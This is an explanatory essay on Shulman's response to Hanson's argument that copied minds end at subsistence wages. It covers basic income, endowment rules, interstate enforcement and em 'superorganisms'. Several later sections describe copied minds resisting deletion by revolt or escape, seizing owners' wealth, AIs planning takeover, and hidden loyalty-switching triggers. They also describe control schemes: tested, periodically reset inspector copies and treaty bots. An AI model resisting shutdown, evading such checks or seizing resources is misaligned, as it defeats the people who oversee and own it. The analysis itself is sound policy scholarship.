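# Carl Shulman's reply to Robin Hanson on subsistence wages for copied minds

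## Why does Hanson expect copied minds to earn only subsistence wages?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that if software could do everything a human worker does, competition would drive people to keep copying it until each copy earned no more than it cost to run. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, accepts much of the economics in this argument. But in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that the outcome is not inevitable, because societies could enforce limits on copying.

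Hanson mostly has in mind software called an em, short for emulation, which is a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original to have the same mental habits and skills. In *The Age of Em*, the book-length version of the argument, Hanson (2016) supposes that engineers will learn, perhaps within a century, to scan a brain and run a model with the same connections cheaply on a fast computer. Copying an em would then require only another set of hardware. The copy would start with all of the first em's memories, and the two would lead separate lives from then on.

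### From one lawyer to millions

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) uses the example of a contract lawyer and calls copied minds by the older word "uploads". Someone offers to pay for a copy of the lawyer. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there is more of her around, so she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy can earn some minimum income. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could manage even without a gift, by borrowing the price of her own hardware and repaying the loan out of wages, and still be glad to exist. So the lawyer agrees. The same reasoning holds for each further copy until lawyers' wages have dropped to her minimum.

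Wages would fall even if most uploads refused such offers. A few who accept are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up, because each can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. The wage then falls toward the lowest that any competent lawyer among them will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs even though the profession has grown, and a large share of those still practising are copies of one person. Wages fall more slowly in trades where no upload has any training, as copies borrow money to learn them.

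Wages would stop falling if uploads decided that further copies weren't worth making at the going wage, or if a lower income would no longer keep them running. Hanson expected the reluctance to make copies not to last, since the minds most willing to work for little would soon outnumber the rest. Wages would then fall to subsistence, which just covers the cost of keeping the worker going. For an em, this is mostly hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula: the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. Divided among a million copies, even a very expensive legal education would add almost nothing to each one's wage.

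Economists call the end state a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population able to grow faster than output will grow until its members only just get by. According to Hanson, rich countries escaped this because their economies came to grow faster than their populations. Ems don't need the two decades of raising and training that children do, so their number can grow as fast as factories make hardware.

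### A worked example

In an invented example, an em earns 100 a day and its hardware costs 1 a day. The wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so four times as many workers means half the wage. Copying is profitable as long as the wage is above 1.

| Doublings | Ems for each original worker | Daily wage of each | Total daily wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
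| 5 | 32 | 17.7 | 566 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 3,200 |
| 13.3 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Copying stops when there are 10,000 times as many workers as at the start, after a little more than 13 doublings. By then, total wages have risen a hundredfold, but each worker's wage has fallen to a hundredth of its original level, and all of it is spent on hardware.

The example also shows roughly how much collusion would help. Suppose one original controlled all copying and wanted the largest total surplus of wages over hardware costs. She would stop at 2,500 copies, where the wage is 2, which is twice subsistence but only a fiftieth of what the work paid before.

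### What the argument assumes

Hanson states two of the assumptions in his book: that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reproduced the passage on the blog Econlib. According to the same passage, copying makes the most talented em as plentiful as any other, so most of the premium for talent disappears. An economy that now hires few lawyers because they cost more than janitors would then hire more lawyers.

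Hanson's forecast also rests on a larger assumption, that markets are competitive and nobody effectively limits copying. He grants that strong global coordination could prevent subsistence wages, but says it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He starts his analysis with low regulation but does not mean this as a recommendation. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he told the bioethicist James Hughes that economists begin with the simplest model, which usually has little regulation, and then vary it. He also doubted that a legal minimum wage for ems could stay far above the cost of their hardware. His forecast is therefore conditional on nobody managing to prevent the outcome, and Shulman's reply addresses that condition directly.

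Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs as ems, and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, each consisting of all the copies descended from one original. (In 1994 he thought that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.) The book's working assumption is that the economy doubles every month. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, puts the present doubling time at about 15 years. If hardware also doubled every month, the fall in the worked example would take little more than a year.

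### Low wages, wealth and misery

A copy who earns a subsistence wage can still have a higher income if she owns wealth. The lawyer's copy lives on her wages plus the interest on her endowment, which is the wealth she owns. If she starts out with shares or land, she can live well even if her wage barely pays for her hardware. Hanson argued that ordinary humans could also live on their wealth. Those who held a spread of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer every year. People with only their labour to sell would lose. For them he suggested taxing uploads and copies, but he pointed out that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

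Writing on Econlib, Caplan questioned how long the human owners would keep their property, since fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. He estimated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered a comfortable human retirement as "a reasonable hope" and could promise nothing beyond the year or two that the em era might last. That is a fair clarification, but it does not rebut Caplan's calculation.

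Hanson also does not think that low wages would make ems miserable. In his book, ems work perhaps 12 hours of every day they experience, and their pay covers little beyond their upkeep. But they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and they spend their leisure in very comfortable virtual surroundings. He told Hughes that it is good to create a being whose life is worth living. Raising em wages far above cost would keep most possible ems from existing, which he considers a reason against doing it, though not a decisive one. Readers who give no weight to people who might have existed will find his low-wage future much less appealing.

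### Caplan's objections

Two of the ten objections that Caplan published in June 2016 bear on wages. In one, he argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics without much of a private life, and hold them as unpaid slaves under threat of pain or deletion. Hanson replied that slavery has been uncommon even where competition was fierce, and that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, he added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Caplan replied on Econlib that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. He also said that the research on motivation that Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit.

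Caplan has a point about the ems' quality of life that Hanson's evidence doesn't really address, but it does little to weaken the wage argument. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a formal model that predates the book, Hanson found that machine workers' pay falls with the price of computers, whether they own themselves and repay debts or somebody else owns them. An owner who can buy another em for the price of its hardware has no reason to pay more than that for its work. Competition among owners then removes the profit from slavery as well.

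The other objection is that the economy would grow more slowly than Hanson expects. Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson had based it on an estimate that today's manufacturing equipment could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and on the size of the earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Caplan answered that there would be bottlenecks such as zoning, permits and natural resources, and put the odds of monthly doubling, given ems, at one in a million. Hanson said that someone could have raised the same doubts before the earlier jumps. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles. He seems to have the stronger argument, since two past jumps are weak evidence for a third. But slower growth mostly delays the outcome, since thirteen doublings would lead to the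 same result even if they came every five years and took 65 years in total.

Caplan and Hanson agreed more about wages than the tone suggests. In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan said he agreed almost completely with Hanson that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages, while humans would continue to consume well above subsistence.

### AI systems that are not ems

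Much of the argument also applies to AI systems that aren't based on scanned brains. Anyone who has an AI system's files can run another copy for the price of the computing, with training costs spread over all the copies, and an investor will pay for another copy as long as it earns more than it costs. The argument no longer needs the step in which the lawyer consents to being copied, because the owner of an AI system can decide to copy it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collects expert forecasts, which include the suggestion that minds built by machine learning may multiply quickly while brain simulations face more barriers.

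*Economic impact of AI*, a collection of 2026 reports by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. An agent here is an AI program that carries out tasks on its own. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and a wage tied to that cost would fall just as fast.

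An em can do nearly everything its original could do from its first day, but this does not carry over to AI systems. They take over some tasks before others, and until they can do most tasks, they also make the remaining human work more valuable. In Hanson's formal model, human wages rise while computers do few jobs and fall with computer prices once computers do most jobs, unless people will pay extra for service by a human. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* illustrates the stage when both effects are present. In its most extreme case, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent below where they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster.

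For the later stage, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. A worker's pay then settles at or below the value of the compute needed to replicate that worker. For those who compete directly with AI it is

wage = A × c

where c is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work the person does, and A is the extra output that one more unit of compute yields. Some work may stay in human hands, hospitality for instance, but it pays less than this, since otherwise firms would automate it. Labour's share of national income goes to zero.

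Restrepo's model has almost the same mechanism as Hanson's, yet total human wages in it end up no lower than before AI. In the proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before. A competitive economy already employs workers where they add most to output, so they must have been adding at least that much outside the zone. The proof holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to bid against the AI economy for it.

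Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from that scarcity. Labour grows with AI and capital grows with investment, but land stays fixed, so each extra worker adds less output. New technology can keep wages up, perhaps for many years after AI can do all work. Once innovation nears its physical limits, wages fall towards the running cost of an AI, which may be less than the price of a human's food. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett also stresses that people could still live well on dividends or welfare.

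The two models also reveal a weakness in the worked example, where the wage fell steeply because only labour was growing. If capital keeps pace in Barnett's model and land receives 5 percent of income, 13 doublings of labour cut the wage by only about 36 percent. A hundredfold fall would take some 133 doublings, which would require more computers than any planet could hold. Long before then, hardware would become scarce and its rent would rise to match the wage. Ems would still live at subsistence, though they might produce a great deal, and the hardware's owners would collect the surplus.

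## How did Shulman say that subsistence could be avoided?

In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman whether a Malthusian state is inevitable in the long run. Shulman said that living things usually end up in such a state, but that a civilisation could set rules to avoid it.

Neither man mentioned Hanson in this exchange, but Shulman knew the wage argument. Three years earlier, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had repeated it and cited Hanson's work in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020).

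### What Shulman concedes

Shulman began with ecology. Organisms multiply until something stops them, which may be hunger but can also be violence or disease. Crowded animals may kill each other, and an ant species that becomes common in an area may succumb to a disease specific to it. Humans seem to be an exception, because people in many countries have too few children to replace themselves. Simple extrapolation implies that humanity will die out, but Shulman thinks this obviously won't happen, partly because people will build AI that can replicate extremely fast.

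Copies can easily pay for their own creation, as in Hanson's story of the lawyer. Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that factories make tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. With software as efficient as a human mind, those chips could do the work of hundreds of millions of today's AI researchers. One AI that wants copies of itself, or one organisation that makes AIs willing to replicate, is enough for the copies to spread to all the natural resources they can get.

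Shulman said that "collective norm setting" could block evolution towards maximum reproduction, but he did not say how likely this was. The rest of his answer described cases in which the result depends on whose resources the copies can use.

### Separate endowments

In the first case, each individual or organisation owns some natural resources and has no access to anyone else's. An owner who makes many copies has to divide her holding among them, while a neighbour who makes none stays as rich as before. There is still a Malthusian population, but only within the first owner's property.

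The copies can compete for the neighbour's job, so her wage may still fall, but she can live on her wealth, as Hanson also expected. Shulman's first case therefore leaves much of the wage argument intact.

Somebody has to divide up the resources first. In 2024, Shulman pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, and that nobody has allocated those in space either. A country with a large lead in AI could take them. He wants other countries to get assurances against this now, perhaps by treaty, while the leader still needs their help.

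### A basic income for every mind

In Shulman's second case, a government taxes natural resources and pays the proceeds as a universal basic income, in equal shares to every mind above a certain level of complexity. A policy like this would have strong political support. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that auctioning natural resources does little to discourage work or investment, and that people who could earn $500,000 a year from work would still vote for $100 million a year from resource revenue.

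In an invented example, the fund pays out 1,000,000 a day to 10,000 minds, so each gets 100. A mind costs 1 a day to run. If one of them makes a copy, the copy also gets almost 100, and everyone else's payment drops by about 0.01. The lineage that made the copy gains, and the other minds bear nearly all the loss. Each further copy is slightly less profitable, but copying pays until there are a million minds.

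| Minds | Daily payment to each | Left to each after running costs | Left to all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 990,000 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 19 | 950,000 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Restraint by the majority doesn't help. If 9,999 of the original minds never make a copy and the last one's lineage doubles every week, the fund reaches its limit in just under 20 weeks. That lineage then collects 99 percent of the money, and the other 9,999 minds get 1 a day each. If some of them are humans who need 20 a day for food and shelter, their payments no longer cover this by the sixteenth week.

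A larger fund doesn't help for long either. Ten times the money would support ten times as many minds at the same payment of 1, which is why Shulman and Bostrom called the claims of such a population on transfer payments "effectively insatiable". If the minds also work, copying continues until the wage and the payment together equal 1, which leaves the wage below the cost of running a mind.

Shulman made the same argument to 80,000 Hours about a population that includes humans. Ten billion people could live very well on equal shares of the world's resource income, but they could not if a trillion or more AIs also qualified. AIs that spent their payments on replication would become a growing part of the population, and the payment would soon fall below what a human needs, towards the running cost of the cheapest AI that qualifies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list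 of claims offered "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run. With humans alone, the problem would take far longer to appear.

### A minimum endowment for each new mind

People who had been enjoying the basic income would object to losing it. Shulman suggested that they might divide up the wealth and pass a child welfare law that also covers AIs. Anyone who creates a mind would have to give it a certain minimum of resources, and anyone who couldn't provide that would not be allowed to create one.

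Suppose that the 10,000 minds in the example each own resources that yield 100 a day, and that the law sets the minimum at 20. An owner can then make four copies, give each of them 20 and keep 20 for herself. None of the five can make another. The most minds there can ever be is

total resource income ÷ minimum per mind = 1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50,000

and the number gets that high only if every owner goes to the limit. If only one of them wants copies, the population stops at 10,004. Under the basic income, the same single enthusiast took it to a million. The rule would also protect wages to some extent. In the earlier wage example, where ten thousand times as many workers meant a wage of 1, five times as many would leave it at about 45.

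Bostrom had already made the central point in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the book, he argued that population grows to the limit of resources if new minds draw on a common pool, but need not if they draw on their parents' resources.

The ceiling is fixed if the law counts only natural resources. If it also counts wealth that people can produce, the ceiling rises as the economy grows, though each new mind still starts with its minimum.

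Companies could get around such a law in at least two ways. Shulman told 80,000 Hours, in a discussion of AI rights, that rights become "empty shells" if a company can program an AI to send it every dollar the AI receives. The company could give a copy its 20, get the 20 back and use it to endow the next copy. The law would therefore have to guarantee the income for as long as the mind exists and stop makers from designing minds that hand it over. Companies could also build AIs just below the level of complexity at which the law counts something as a mind. These AIs could multiply without any endowment and, if they were good enough at the work, still drive wages down.

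Shulman's own worry was that limits of this kind may forbid lives that would go very well. With advanced technology, a new mind might live far better than anyone does today on a small amount of resources, and he was uneasy about forbidding its creation only because it would lower average income. He described this as an infringement on autonomy. In the example, a minimum of 5 a day would leave room for 200,000 minds, and raising it to 20 would rule out 150,000 of them. If 5 a day buys a happy life, it is hard to see who benefits from the higher minimum except the minds who already exist. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* offers a narrower reason for regulating reproduction, preventing lives that aren't adequately good. That reason supports a minimum, but probably a low one.

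### Jurisdictions that choose differently

Shulman thought that societies, jurisdictions or families could settle on different population sizes and "just coexist", some with many members who have few resources each and others with few members who have a lot each. He said that how far this works depends on how attached people are to policies that can't differ from place to place. Continuous global redistribution is one such policy, since it would bring back the common pool.

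Most minds can live at subsistence even if some jurisdictions avoid it by limiting their populations. Suppose two jurisdictions each have a resource income of 1,000,000 a day. One stays at 10,000 minds with 100 each, and the other grows to a million minds with 1 each, the subsistence level. Half of all the resources then belong to minds who live well, but 99 percent of minds live at subsistence. Whether this counts as avoiding a Malthusian state depends on whether one looks at the jurisdictions or at the minds. Shulman's argument shows that a society can keep itself out of subsistence, but it gives much less reason to expect that the typical copied mind will live above it.

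### War and insecure property

All of this assumes that nobody can take a rich neighbour's resources. Shulman said that a society might instead be in "war and anarchy", without secure property rights. Using resources to support more minds would then leave less for other needs, such as its military. Population growth might stop before every mind was at bare subsistence, but the remaining resources would go into weapons rather than comfort. A society that kept its population low in order to live well would be at risk from one that didn't.

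In 2024, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that restrictions on construction wouldn't hold back an AI-driven boom. If the United States refused to allow the building and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it, he expected the Emirates to go ahead. Places that allowed it might gain military dominance, and he expected their example to push stricter countries to change. Limits on copying minds would face the same pressure wherever extra minds add to output or military strength.

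Distance might protect endowments in the very long run. Right after the Malthusian question, Patel asked about warfare in space, and Shulman said the energy needed to send forces to another star favours the defender. But an attacker that uses a thousand years of a star's output on a conquest could still gain more than it used by holding the captured resources for a billion years. A defender might make attack less attractive by burning up the resources before losing them. Shulman said he didn't know how these considerations balance out.

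### Agreements between governments

If property isn't naturally secure, governments have to secure it. In the Malthusian answer, Shulman said only that people would have to negotiate, with the help of democracy, international relations and sovereignty. He said much more about agreements earlier in the interview (from 1:47:25), but he was discussing countries racing to build unsafe AI, so applying those remarks to copying is an inference.

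In a race, he argued, every government would clearly benefit from spending one to three years on the most dangerous stage instead of a few months, if going slower could avert a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The main obstacle is that governments may not see the risk. Experiments that revealed an AI planning a takeover would make each government more worried and give it more reason to think its rivals were worried too. Mutual transparency and repeated dealings would let each side match the other's restraint. He also warned that once the risk looked as low as 1 percent, people might treat it as zero and go ahead.

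Transparency and repeated dealings would also help with a limit on copying. The argument from shared danger applies less well. No government wants AI to overthrow it, so good evidence of that danger leads governments to cooperate. But proof that copying is profitable won't dissuade a government that expects to gain from being the only one to copy freely.

In the second part of the 2024 interview, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AIs developed under an international agreement should follow its terms and not betray the project for any member state. He thinks the technology to guarantee this doesn't exist yet, since somebody could hide a trigger that switches an AI's loyalties. One partial remedy is for the parties to build the code and training data together, so they can inspect what went into the system even if they can't find every flaw in the result. He also favoured a binding international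 deal on the pace of AI progress around the time AI automates AI research. These proposals don't concern population, but a treaty on copying would need the same kind of trustworthy AI to enforce it.

### Institutions that must never fail

A limit on copying would also have to last. In the podcast's discussion of the far future (from 2:11:41), Shulman said that a society can keep changing for a very long time only if it never enters a state it can't leave, such as extinction or a dictatorship with AI police that obey it forever. His example was a democracy with a 1 in 50 chance of becoming such a dictatorship in each election cycle. With elections every four years, its chance of surviving is about 36 percent over 200 years and about 1 in 24,000 over 2,000 years.

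If there is a devastating war every thousand years of experienced time, minds that run a thousand times faster than humans will have one every calendar year. Caplan had used similar arithmetic against Hanson's hope of a comfortable human retirement. Shulman concluded, more hopefully, that people who neglect dangers a century away would have a strong reason to set up very stable institutions, including a treaty against wars of mass destruction, if the danger might arrive this year.

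Shulman didn't mention copying here, but letting a limit on it lapse looks very hard to reverse. In the basic income example, one lineage becomes 99 percent of the population in 20 weeks. To restore the old payments, somebody would have to delete those minds or cut them off, and if every mind had an equal vote, they would win any election on the matter. Bostrom and Shulman write in *Propositions* that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them.

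They also think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a mind, including private computers. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether it found a crime and then deletes its memory of everything else. Society could not enforce a limit on copying without such access, because a single hidden data centre could hold a very large population.

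### What Shulman expects to happen

By 2024, Shulman was willing to make a prediction, though he still gave no number. He told 80,000 Hours that AI advisers would warn people what an equal basic income would lead to, perhaps within a few years, and that he expected humans to adopt institutions that turned out pretty well for them. Humans might receive pensions, or an endowment that no later government could tax away. The makers of the first AIs might also give them motives to keep humans alive despite the expense, and to arrange later institutions so that this continued. This forecast is about existing humans, and it could come true even if every copied mind lived at subsistence.

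Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, then described two extremes: one where all beings live on the bare minimum, and one where the population stays at today's number and each person owns one ten-billionth of the reachable universe. He preferred something in between, with comfortable humans and some population growth. Shulman replied that a very small share of the resources could give all existing humans a high standard of living, and that people have little selfish use for galaxies from which they could never return. Politics would probably decide what happens to the rest, along with weaker motives such as a taste for beauty, concern for the environment, the wish for many descendants and the wish to make the world better from an impartial point of view. The wish for descendants, at least, favours more minds, so even a society free to choose might choose a large and fairly poor population in distant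 places.

One view among forecasters in *Futures with Digital Minds* is that preventing the creation of digital minds whose combined capacity for harm exceeds humanity's would take strong coordination, which probably won't happen soon enough. A minimum endowment is less drastic than preventing their creation, since anyone who can pay may still make new minds. But it needs much the same oversight of hardware, and it has to be in force before the first lineage starts doubling.

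## Could limits on copying be enforced between rivals?

A country that limits copying has to coexist with countries that don't. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One economy doubles every month, but the other takes two months to double because the country limits copying. After a year, the first economy is 64 times as large as the second, and after two years it is about 4,000 times as large.

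Hanson told Gizmodo's io9 that minimum wage laws for ems could raise wages but might put the jurisdictions that passed them at a disadvantage. People would also evade the laws by running hidden copies of themselves, and they would try harder the further the minimum stood above the market wage. Stopping them might take draconian enforcement. If an em costs 1 a day to run and the legal minimum wage is 20, a hidden copy can undercut every legal worker and still make a large profit. Shulman's minimum endowment creates a similar temptation, because anyone who hides a copy avoids endowing it. Hanson also expected that if most places were cautious about the first ems, the em economy would grow in the few places that weren't, and these would soon dominate the world.

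Enforcing a limit therefore requires police who can find hidden copies at home, and some assurance that rival countries are enforcing it too. Shulman thought copied minds could provide both.

### Would ems accept eviction?

Shulman first discussed enforcement in a 2008 post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, which asked how Hanson's unrestricted market would protect its own property rights. In that market, ems rent their hardware and lose it when they can't pay. Small differences in productivity determine which ems can pay, and training keeps changing which ems are most productive. An em on a subsistence wage can't afford thousands of hours of study, so investors train one em and then copy it. The copies displace everyone who lacks the training.

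In Shulman's example, a Google server farm houses millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all specialised in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent. They know Google will soon delete them all. They might accept this, or they might turn to politics or violence, with help from the many other ems who expect the same fate.

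Shulman pointed out that political and military power often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal ownership. He concluded that ems would probably seize the owners' wealth unless the owners had reliable means of making them obey. But if such means exist, somebody could use obedient ems to create a singleton, Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one highest decision-making body that can prevent challenges to itself. A singleton could limit copying everywhere. Hanson's forecast therefore requires that owners control ems well enough to protect their property, and that nobody uses such control to end the competition.

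Hanson answered the next day in a post later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that most of these societies were not totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could install hardware that tracks and disables ems due for repossession, bring in new versions slowly so that rebels find it hard to coordinate, and train only ems who have never revolted, even in simulations. Other copies of the same em could own its hardware and shut it down. Some owners might have to promise retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality.

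Shulman agreed in the comments that such methods could work, and took this as support for his own conclusion. He asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to use them to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no number, but said that repossessing hardware and checking for a peaceful work history did not seem "remotely sufficient" to produce a totalitarian world regime. Hanson is right about repossession, which thousands of rival owners could practise without any of them gaining power over the others. But if an employer can use simulated revolts to test whether an em would ever rebel, a government can probably test whether it would ever betray the state, and recruit its police from those who pass.

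### Why competition might produce superorganisms

Shulman developed this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argued that competition would favour such groups, mainly because they can copy and delete their members freely.

Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save an em when it was most productive, run a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer task, the em would first learn what it needed, and the superorganism would save a new version to copy for each part of the work. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try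 to escape.

The larger gains might come from experiments. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would do harm, but the few that helped would add up over time. A superorganism could profit from its improvements without patents, because its members would refrain from flooding the market with copies.

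At subsistence, a small advantage is enough to drive out rivals. Suppose every em earns 1 a day, exactly the rent of its hardware, and a superorganism finds a way to earn 1.1 on the same hardware. It can profitably rent more hardware until the rent reaches 1.1, and by then an em who still earns 1 can't afford to run.

Shulman didn't think such ems would need strange beliefs. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's work. Only a few people with such attitudes would have to become ems, since their copies could fill the economy.

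Countries would face the same pressure as companies, since one that allowed these practices could outgrow one that banned them. A society of superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Ordinary people would consider a first strike disastrous if it destroyed the enemy but retaliation killed 90 percent of their own population, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had built new hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would become dominant unless a singleton prevented it.

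### Copies as police and treaty inspectors

The same methods could produce officials whom a government can trust. The government would put copies of one saved em through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect their software directly. If they passed, copies of that em would staff the police, the army and the bureaucracy. After a short period of work, each would be replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, before experience could change its loyalties. Shulman imagined a state could run as many as one such copy for every other resident, and said the rules they could enforce included limits on em reproduction.

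Inspection would be affordable if the limit worked. In the earlier example, the law guaranteed each mind at least 20 a day and a mind cost 1 a day to run, so a personal inspector for everyone would take at most 5 percent of anyone's income. A population at bare subsistence couldn't pay for any inspectors.

Shulman imagined a treaty between two governments that distrust each other, each made up of copies from its own superorganism. Both would send copies to joint teams that check everyone in both countries for violations. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and every member could inspect the sensor input. Each member would also have an independent way to alert the outside world, so neither side could suppress what the other had seen.

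Governments usually fear that inspectors will also spy. Shulman therefore proposed making the team's messages public and too short to hide a code in. Regularly restoring the team to a saved state would erase whatever else it had learned. Other governments could add copies of their own, until the teams covered the whole world and amounted to a singleton.

A government could staff its inspectorate as soon as it had one suitable em. It would not need to wait for superorganisms to take over the economy, and it would have good reason not to wait, since wages would probably be at subsistence by then.

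Rivals would still have to trust the software they built together. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi discusses a similar proposal for "treaty bots", robots that former adversaries would jointly build to enforce an agreement. Assadi's counterexample is the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write malicious code that looks harmless to expert judges. That year's task was to write a program that compares an object with a real nuclear weapon and answers only yes or no. The winner secretly changed how much of the data the program analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling fake weapons. Assadi adds that the trick might have failed in a language that lets people prove what a program does, although they could still misunderstand what they had proved.

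Shulman warned that the police who could uphold a liberal democratic constitution could also sustain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators have always had to worry that their soldiers might refuse an order or change sides, but they would have much less to fear from soldiers who began every shift in the same loyal state. Shulman judged that superorganisms raise the risk of a singleton with bad values but lower the risks of unrestrained competition. Even a well-meant limit could be dangerous if nobody could later correct a minimum that was too high or a definition of a mind that excluded some minds.

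He also thought that a singleton would become infeasible once ems had spread into space. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Colonists who left without inspectors could multiply many times before anyone at home knew. Competition might then lead colonists to "burn the cosmic commons", Hanson's phrase for using up nearly all available resources to colonise faster.

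### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias in 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought Shulman had shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than present ones, not that they would grow to include a whole civilisation.

He began with the effort needed to keep values the same. He observed that successful species and organisations enforce a lot of shared values within a brain, a team or a firm, but much less within a species or a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change too. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and if so, finding and removing differences would take a lot of effort.

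This is good evidence against superorganisms the size of a civilisation, although no firm or nation has ever been able to return its members to a saved state. It is much weaker evidence against a loyal police force. Hanson added that all the workers in some range of jobs would naturally be copies of one intensely trained em, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. Inspecting data centres could well be such a job.

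Hanson also argued that even perfectly matched values are "consistent with quite poor coordination". Two inspectors who both want to uphold a treaty may still disagree about whether a data centre's power use is suspicious. But Shulman's joint teams rely on each side having somebody present who will report a suspected violation, not on the two sides sharing values. The objection matters more after the report, when governments must agree on what happened and punish the offender. Shulman's paper mentions punishment only in passing, and a rival that doubles every month could be too strong to punish if the others spend half a year arguing.

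Hanson also objected that superorganisms would innovate less. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. The em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task. Minds altered for extreme loyalty might also lose some mental agility. Shulman's method of saving new versions after training helps with specialisation, but it produces many different templates, whose values may diverge.

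Inspectors would have a milder form of the problem. People who hide copies will invent new tricks, and an inspector who is reset to an earlier saved state forgets the ones it has seen. The government could save a new version that knows these tricks, but it would have to test that version's loyalty again, and its treaty partners would want to check it too.

Finally, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they didn't need to share values with their competitors. An em could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay. This would favour ems who accept such deals peacefully, but it would require much less selection than producing ems devoted to a superorganism. Ems would need property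 rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, so applying those rights among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

This is a strong reply to the productivity argument. Hanson told io9 that an em who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who then rests for 16 hours. If ems will agree by contract to such short lives, employers can get much of the benefit that Shulman attributed to superorganisms.

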